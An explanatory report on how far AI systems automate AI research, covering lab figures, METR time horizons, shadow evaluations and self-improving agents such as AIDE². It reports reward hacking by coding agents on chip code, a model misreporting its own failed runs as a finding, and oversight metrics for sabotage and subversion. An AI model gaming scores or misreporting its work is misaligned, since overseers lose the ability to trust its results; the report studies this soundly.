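According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. Using a second model guards against some errors but not those the two share, so if both overrate AI's contribution, the 26 per cent is too high.

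A constant bias would distort the trend less than the level. But the trend can also mislead, because the share of tasks above a cut-off can jump when little has changed. Suppose the judge could give fractional scores and a quarter of all tasks scored 3.4 in February, which rounds to 3. If those tasks scored 3.6 by August, they would round to 4, and the share that Claude "leads" would rise from zero to a quarter. AI is probably doing much more at Anthropic than it was in February, but not 26 times as much.

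"Leads" also implies less human control than it may seem to. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the definition requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the work, but not to understand it. Work could therefore count as a 4 even if approval has become a formality and the work is closer to a 5.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. Such evaluators are limited in what they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

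### What the code figures measure

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Claude leads a far smaller share of the research. The two shares can differ this much because a model can write nearly every line of a program while a person decides what the program is for.

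The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Its staff don't fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

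More code can also mean more low-priority work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes were useful but did not save the company four years of work.

The test in which Claude sped up training code 52-fold is closer to research. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which is a small version of the research cycle. But Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, so the test leaves out the stages at which people are still better.

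### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached this goal. It defines the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

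On Epoch AI's scale, that is a 3 or 4 for well-defined tasks. The definition doesn't require the system to choose a problem or judge whether an answer matters.

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how its researchers work. They use coding agents throughout the day. In August 2026 they ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power by then. Fewer researchers ask colleagues for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments noticed attendance falling, and one has stopped holding them so that it can work on other improvements.

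The most direct evidence is the agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them, which generally rose between January and July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. More than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits "under human direction", but it means a researcher often could not hand over even a day's work and come back for the result.

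OpenAI gives no score that a system must reach to count as an intern, so outsiders cannot check the claim against a fixed standard. The claim is still plausible. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Brown is not an independent source, but OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-5.6 by September.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and watching training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Share of output is a poor measure of influence, because deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. An agent could therefore have a large say in planning but write little about it. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities is better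 evidence that planning remains human work.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that would choose its own questions and need less supervision when it runs experiments. If OpenAI succeeds, AI will do more of the work in the first row of the table of stages, where it does very little today.

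### Why the last tenth matters

Suppose that in each research cycle a team spends nine working days designing experiments, writing code, running it and analysing the output, and one day choosing the problem and judging the result. If AI makes the nine days' work instant but choosing and judging still take a day, the cycle shrinks from ten days to one. The team is then ten times as fast, and further improvements in AI's coding can't make it any faster.

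Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that work is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that work is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 100 |

We can apply the formula to Anthropic's ratings if we pretend that shares of work are shares of time and use made-up speed-ups. Suppose Claude makes the 26 per cent of work it leads ten times as fast and another 64 per cent twice as fast, but doesn't speed up the remaining 10 per cent. Research as a whole is then about 2.2 times as fast. Making the 26 per cent instant raises this only to 2.4, because most of the remaining time goes to work that people and Claude do together.

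Once AI does nine tenths of the research cycle instantly, a new model that is better only at those tasks can't speed up research any further, and the feedback loop stops. The loop continues only if the new model takes over some of the work people still do or makes better use of each cycle. At that stage, a system that chooses problems slightly better could therefore matter more than one that writes code a hundred times as fast.

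The tenfold limit assumes that the human work still takes one day, but it may well take longer because someone has to check the extra code and results. If checking adds a second day, the limit falls to fivefold. Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude can do some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai.

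Experiments also take time, even when no human is involved. If three of the nine days go to waiting for small models to train, and AI can't shorten the training, four days remain and the speed-up is 2.5.

Running several projects at once doesn't avoid the limit. If each cycle needs one day of a researcher's judgment, the researcher can direct ten cycles in ten days instead of one, which is again a factor of ten. However, a team can replace some judgment with computing power. If experiments need little enough computing power, a team with five ideas can test them all instead of arguing about which is best.

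Anthropic makes a related argument when it considers whether its evidence leaves out the work that matters most. In its view, ideas that change the field come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this. Anthropic also thinks research taste may be another skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, and it reports early gains on tests of choosing the next research step. The value of scaling and fixing is a good reason to expect large gains before AI has any research taste, but human judgment would still limit progress, because people still have to decide what to scale up and whether a fix has worked.

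### Signs of automation that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how much of the research cycle AI carries out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the relevant ones cover software engineering, while real research has unclear objectives, takes longer and involves coordination across projects. Some benchmark answers may have leaked into the training data. Most benchmarks also test an AI working alone, though in practice it works with people. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also finds the existing evidence insufficient and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release.

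A high score shows that AI could do some research tasks. To find out how much it actually does, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose looking for changes in the company around it. They list fourteen metrics, ten of which bear on the extent of automation. Seven of these come from inside the organisation:

| Metric | Sign that AI is doing more of the research |
|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger gains, broken down by type of task |
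| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI helps to set research agendas or decide on training runs and deployment |
| Researchers' time | Hours move from routine work to other activities, such as checking |
| Headcount and performance | The company needs fewer researchers, or the gap between them widens |
| Use of computing power | A larger share goes to running AI inside the company |
| Capital share | Computing takes up more of the research budget |
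| Permission lists | AI may take significant actions without human approval |

The other three are benchmark scores themselves, trials that compare AI alone with people alone and with mixed teams, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If mixed teams beat AI alone in the trials, people still contribute something.

Researchers' time is the most useful of these for the tenfold calculation, because it shows how long the human stages take and whether they are getting longer. Measuring it requires software that tracks what employees do all day, which raises privacy problems.

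No single metric is reliable. If a company is expanding, its headcount can keep rising while AI takes over more of the work. The capital share also rises when a company trains a bigger model, whether people or AI do the research. Surveys are easy to run, but METR has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers from them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together.

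The remaining four metrics concern human oversight. One tests whether a company's safeguards would catch an AI that the company had told to sabotage research, and another tests whether models tend to misbehave in research work. The other two count real attempts at subversion and defects in AI-produced work, with the defects sorted by how closely people had checked the work. A company has good reason to worry if AI takes part in more important decisions while defects in the AI's work increase, a pattern that benchmark scores would not reveal.

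None of the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published shows whether staff understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues consider the rate of human intervention the closest substitute, but a researcher may step in because the output looks wrong, without understanding the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they couldn't explain it, work on that research would stop until they could.

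## How long and how open-ended a problem the system can handle

The longer an agent can work on a problem before going wrong, the less often people have to step into the research cycle. This length of time is fairly easy to measure when a program can check the answer. It is much harder to measure on open-ended problems, where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Agents have also done much worse on these problems.

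### Computing a time horizon

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours, because √(2 × 8) = 4.

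The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the length of the task. METR (2026) writes the curve as a logistic function, which is equivalent to

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and t is the length of the task. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the AI's actual successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

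Here are two invented models that both have a 50 per cent horizon of four hours.

| Length of task for a skilled human | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 1 hour | 80 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 4 hours | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 16 hours | 20 per cent | 33 per cent |

An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If h is four hours, the task has to be a quarter of that length, or one hour, when β is 1, and a sixteenth, or 15 minutes, when β is 0.5. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore much shorter than the 50 per cent one, especially when a low β makes the curve shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of just over one hour.

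The curves are shallow partly because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR tried changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This allowed a steeper curve, which nearly doubled the model's 80 per cent horizon. But its 50 per cent horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

Whether the 50 per cent or the 80 per cent horizon matters more depends on whether anyone checks the work. If a researcher can test an answer in a minute, a 50 per cent success rate is often good enough. But if an agent has to get five steps right in a row with no checks, it succeeds 3 per cent of the time when each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, and 33 per cent of the time when each has an 80 per cent chance.

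### What the hours mean

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR bases these times on contractors who are new to the project, so the model can't necessarily do what an experienced employee who knows the project does in 12 hours. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

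A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most research, since each one is self-contained and a program can score the result. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study. In follow-up work, their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

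### METR's update of November 2026

By spring 2026 the best models had nearly outgrown METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

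Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

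A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. If the faster trend continued for another year, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times have a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

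Even if the doubling time is reliable, some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons may have come from crossing this range of similar difficulty.

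The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative. The 27-hour figure is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show which view was right.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

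But these abilities are improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably clear this bar and still not be one METR would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Horizons on the labs' own work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on how well agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

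A success rate of 46 per cent at two to four hours implies a 50 per cent horizon of around three hours or less, compared with more than a day on METR's new tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80 per cent success, where METR horizons projected from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections from June to October.

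Some of this gap arises because METR counts the hours a contractor new to the project would need, which is more than an employee would need for the same job at OpenAI. This can hardly explain the whole 33-fold gap. Naam also compares the companies' data with projections, not with METR's measurements. Still, the internal figures are probably the better guide to how much research a lab can hand over, while METR's better reflect what agents can do once someone has specified the task well.

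### Shadow evaluations

In all these tasks, someone else has already defined success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions where experts judged success. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a strong machine-learning paper that was not yet public, then had members of the original research team review the agent's paper as if for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

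The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, co-written by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how language models' personas are structured and how far they can be controlled. The other, from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it was meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments on GPUs, and full web access. It could also send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

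Both papers were clear rejections.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering with little help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault for them, a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also started with hypotheses much like the experts' first ideas, and each agent produced minor findings that interested the reviewers.

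The agents made poor decisions about what to do with those ideas. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could help, a conclusion that one reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

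Feedback didn't help the agents much. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it listed these alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the experiment.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Neither bias seems likely to have lowered a good paper's score to a 1 or a 2. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date.

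The agents in this study were given a good question, whereas those in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had to find their own. Two AI models reviewed the five resulting papers. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they considered the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviewers are not very reliable judges of research, but these results fit the same pattern of sound work on questions that didn't much need answering.

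### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Most research is less ambitious than a NeurIPS paper, so agents might do better on a research group's everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded their work by the standards that apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

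That does not make the job 65 per cent automated, because Epoch AI would reject or revise every one of these pieces of work if an employee handed it in, and someone has to find the mistakes before fixing them. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

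Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates this step in its daily work.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. A lab that used the index to predict how much a new model would help its researchers could therefore be quite wrong.

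### Choosing the next step

Research judgment also involves many small decisions, and Anthropic has tested Claude on these. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

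Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic says the comparison is not like for like. It chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being judged better. The test includes no moments when the researcher was right, so it can't show how often Claude would have spoiled a session that was going well. A Claude judge may also favour the kind of suggestion Claude makes.

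The improvement is more informative than either figure because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. With a sample that small, chance could easily move each percentage by about four points, but a rise of 13 points is probably real. Anthropic calls it an early signal that models are getting better at the decisions research depends on, which seems fair.

### Can many attempts replace judgment?

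One reading of this evidence is that agents still need people's judgment, which caps the acceleration, just as one day of choosing and judging limited the ten-day research cycle to a tenfold speed-up. Another is that an agent doesn't need to know which idea is good if it can easily try them all. The agents that closed 97 per cent of the gap in Anthropic's supervision problem, and the Claude models that sped up training code 52-fold, had a score they could use to measure their progress.

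The second reading depends on how accurately ideas can be tested. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. With a perfect test, an agent with no judgment about which ideas are promising can try all hundred and keep the one that works. Now suppose the test also passes 5 per cent of the bad ideas. About six ideas pass, and five of them don't work. Trying a thousand ideas produces about ten good ones among sixty that pass, so the proportion is no better. A researcher whose judgment is good enough that one idea in ten works would get about ten good ones among fifteen from only a hundred tests.

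The agent can retest the ideas that passed. Most bad ideas that passed by luck will then fail, so search again makes up for the lack of judgment with little extra effort. But bad ideas that passed because the test measures the wrong thing will pass every time. GPT-6 Astra's empty answers were an error of this kind, and rerunning the experiment with the same settings would have confirmed the false finding. Search can therefore replace judgment about which idea to try much more easily than judgment about what counts as success.

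More attempts don't help with a problem that is beyond the model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50 per cent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

How far search can go depends on which parts of AI research have a quick and reliable score.

| How soon a score is available | Examples in AI research |
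|---|---|
| Within minutes or hours | Making training code faster; fixing a bug that a test detects; lowering a small model's error within a fixed budget; reproducing a published result from its code |
| Only after a large or slow experiment | Finding out whether a method that helps small models also helps the largest ones |
| No agreed score | Choosing a research direction; designing a useful evaluation; deciding what evidence would settle a question; knowing when to give up on an approach |

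Search already works well on the tasks in the first row. Labs can also train models directly on these tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically, and cautioned that it may not extend to other work. In the second row, each attempt takes a lot of computing power, so the search is limited by how many experiments a lab can run. Anthropic's supervision result, which did not carry over cleanly to larger models, belongs partly in this row.

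The two readings conflict mainly in the third row. AI could move some of this work into the first row by learning to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers rejected the bad drafts quite reliably, even though the agents could not write better ones. If the reviewers can really recognise quality, labs could train agents to do better research by using the reviewers' verdicts as a score.

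There are reasons to doubt that AI systems can judge research reliably yet. One of the outside reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious problem if they are used to choose among AI-written papers. Detailed marking schemes may help. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compares assessments based on schemes written in advance with scientists' verdicts on AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. The two agreed most on whether a paper had done what it set out to do, which is easier to specify than whether the result was worth having.

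Present evidence suggests that the cap applies to open-ended research, but that search gets around it when there is a good way to score results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the leading labs' progress comes from each kind of work. If most of it comes from work like that in the first row, AI could greatly speed up its own development while remaining poor at choosing questions. The cap may also rise, since models are getting better at choosing next steps and designing evaluations.

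Testing whether AI can judge research is easier. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations saw only bad papers, so they may have recognised poor quality or just rejected everything. Someone could give them a mix of unpublished papers, some that experts admire and some that experts would reject. If the reviewers ranked them as the experts did, a lab could have agents write a hundred papers and ask its researchers to read only the few ranked highest.

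## Whether the improved system is better at improving

In repeated optimisation, an agent that tries a thousand ideas and keeps the few that work can improve a program enormously without getting any better at improving programs. Recursion requires the system to get better at making improvements. If version one made version two, then version two must make a better version three than version one would have made.

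Published studies rarely check whether an improved system is better at improving. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 114 studies of self-improving AI, 90 of which call their own system recursively self-improving. Twenty-six studies claim that their improver, the part that proposes changes, got better. Only four of those 26 compare an earlier improver with a later one on the same starting system with the same budget.

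### A test for the improver

Rising scores can't show whether a system has become better at improving, because the improver and the system it works on usually change together. Suppose a program goes from 40 to 60 per cent in the first round and from 60 to 70 per cent in the second. The improver may have got better even though the second gain is smaller, because there was less room left for improvement. An unchanged improver can also produce a larger gain when it reaches a program with a large flaw that is easy to fix. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each version of the system is always paired with its own improver, no number of such runs can show whether a change in the gains came from the improver or from the program it worked on.

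Their remedy is a swap test, in which the earlier and the later improver both work on the same system. A thorough version goes like this:

1. Freeze both improvers, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Give both the same system to improve. It has to be identical, because two programs with equal scores can differ a lot in how easy they are to improve.
3. Give both the same budget of money, chips and time. Counting candidates is not enough, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, because some candidates cost more to produce and check than others.
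4. Score the results on tasks that played no part in the search, including the choice of which version to submit.
5. Use an evaluator that neither improver can alter, and that doesn't make the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search.
6. Run each improver several times and report the spread.
7. Repeat the comparison for later generations.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that the later improver must produce a real gain, not just beat the earlier one. Otherwise it could pass by doing less damage than the earlier one did.

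Suppose a program scores 50. If version one of the improver raises the score to 60 on average and version two raises it to 63, version two is better by three points. If version three raises the same program's score to 67, the gain from one version to the next is growing. If version three reaches only 64, it is still better than version two, but the gain is shrinking. Passing the test once is therefore evidence of recursion but not of acceleration, which depends on the elasticity condition.

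Step 4 guards against mistaking luck for improvement. Suppose an improver makes 99 proposals, none better than the original program, and a noisy test scores them. A loop that keeps every proposal with a new highest score will accept about four of them on average, according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng. The final version will appear to have gained about 2.5 times the typical size of the noise, even though it is no better than the original.

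### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program around it. This surrounding program, or harness, contains the instructions, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. Each round has four steps:

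1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. It examines the parent's failures and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. A coding benchmark scores the new agent. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The best agent's lineage included two such drops in score.

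After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Luck probably accounts for part of the rise, because the same benchmark had guided the search. But the final agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a coding benchmark not used in that run, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent.

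Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. Its early gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that letting the improver change helped. The comparison isn't a swap test, because the two runs worked on different agents after the first few rounds.

The argument that the improver got better assumes that an agent which is better at coding tasks is also better at rewriting itself. But Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be.

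The agents also couldn't change some parts of the improver, including how the archive worked and how the system chose parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add in *Hyperagents* that the procedure for proposing features was fixed too. Their own system lets agents rewrite that procedure. They took improvers that had developed while working on paper review and robot reward design, and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The improvers still worked well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred improver rather than the agent it had been working on. This is probably the best evidence from these systems that an improver can get better in a general way, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim that the improver speeds itself up.

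### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, tried something closer to AI research. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a score to improve, and edits the code until a fixed budget runs out. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the inner agent's own code and past grades, then proposes a rewrite of that agent's code.

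Each rewritten agent then works on tasks in machine learning, competition-style programming and harness design. Its grade comes from hidden data, so it can't raise the grade by tuning its answers to the scores it sees. AIDE² keeps the rewrite if the grade is the highest so far.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Weco's own report, describes an eight-day run without human intervention. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years.

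The final agent, version 85, differs from the starting agent mainly in how it searches and what it remembers. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. Version 85 uses five strategies, from conservative to aggressive, and shifts its effort towards whichever is doing well. Every five steps, it also tries to improve its best solution under a different strategy.

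The starting agent put its entire history into every prompt, and some of its runs ended because the prompt became too long for the model. Version 85 writes itself a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for trying things.

Version 85 has a rule to stop it from submitting a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on finished runs, it never changed which solution was chosen. They also can't say which of the other components produce the gains.

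#### Did the gains transfer?

The seven accepted rewrites are weak evidence by themselves. If 99 proposals were all useless, about four would still be accepted by chance. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four. Stronger evidence comes from benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Test | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 | Weco's production agent |
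|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: programming contests (performance score) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench: machine-learning competitions (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench: machine-learning research code (per cent improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2: weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Reward hacking on chip code (per cent) | 55 | 39 | 32 | 39 |

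Version 85 clearly beats the starting agent on all four benchmarks. This is good evidence that AIDE² produced a better research agent, especially since none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting.

The comparison between Version 85 and the agent from Weco's engineers is less clear. The two agents are level on FML-Bench, and the difference on MLE-Bench is small enough to be chance. The weather result comes from one task with three attempts. Version 85 has a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the engineers' agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the stripped-down starting agent.

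Progress also seems to have slowed. Between versions 47 and 85, only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain.

#### Less gaming of the score

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. To test for it, Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on AI chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training runs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program had looked faster in isolation but lost more than half of its speed-up in the training run, or crashed.

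The rate fell from 55 per cent in the starting agent to 32 per cent in version 85, though nobody had selected for this. Out of 38 cases, that is a fall from about 21 to about 12. This is more convincing than the small difference between version 85 and Weco's production agent, which had about 15.

The measure doesn't distinguish cheating from honest failure, so an agent that writes sturdier code gets a lower rate whether or not it was trying to cheat. Every coding prompt in Version 85 also includes a reminder that hidden data will determine the score and that robust solutions are preferable. That reminder may account for part of the improvement.

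### The part of the test that AIDE² passes

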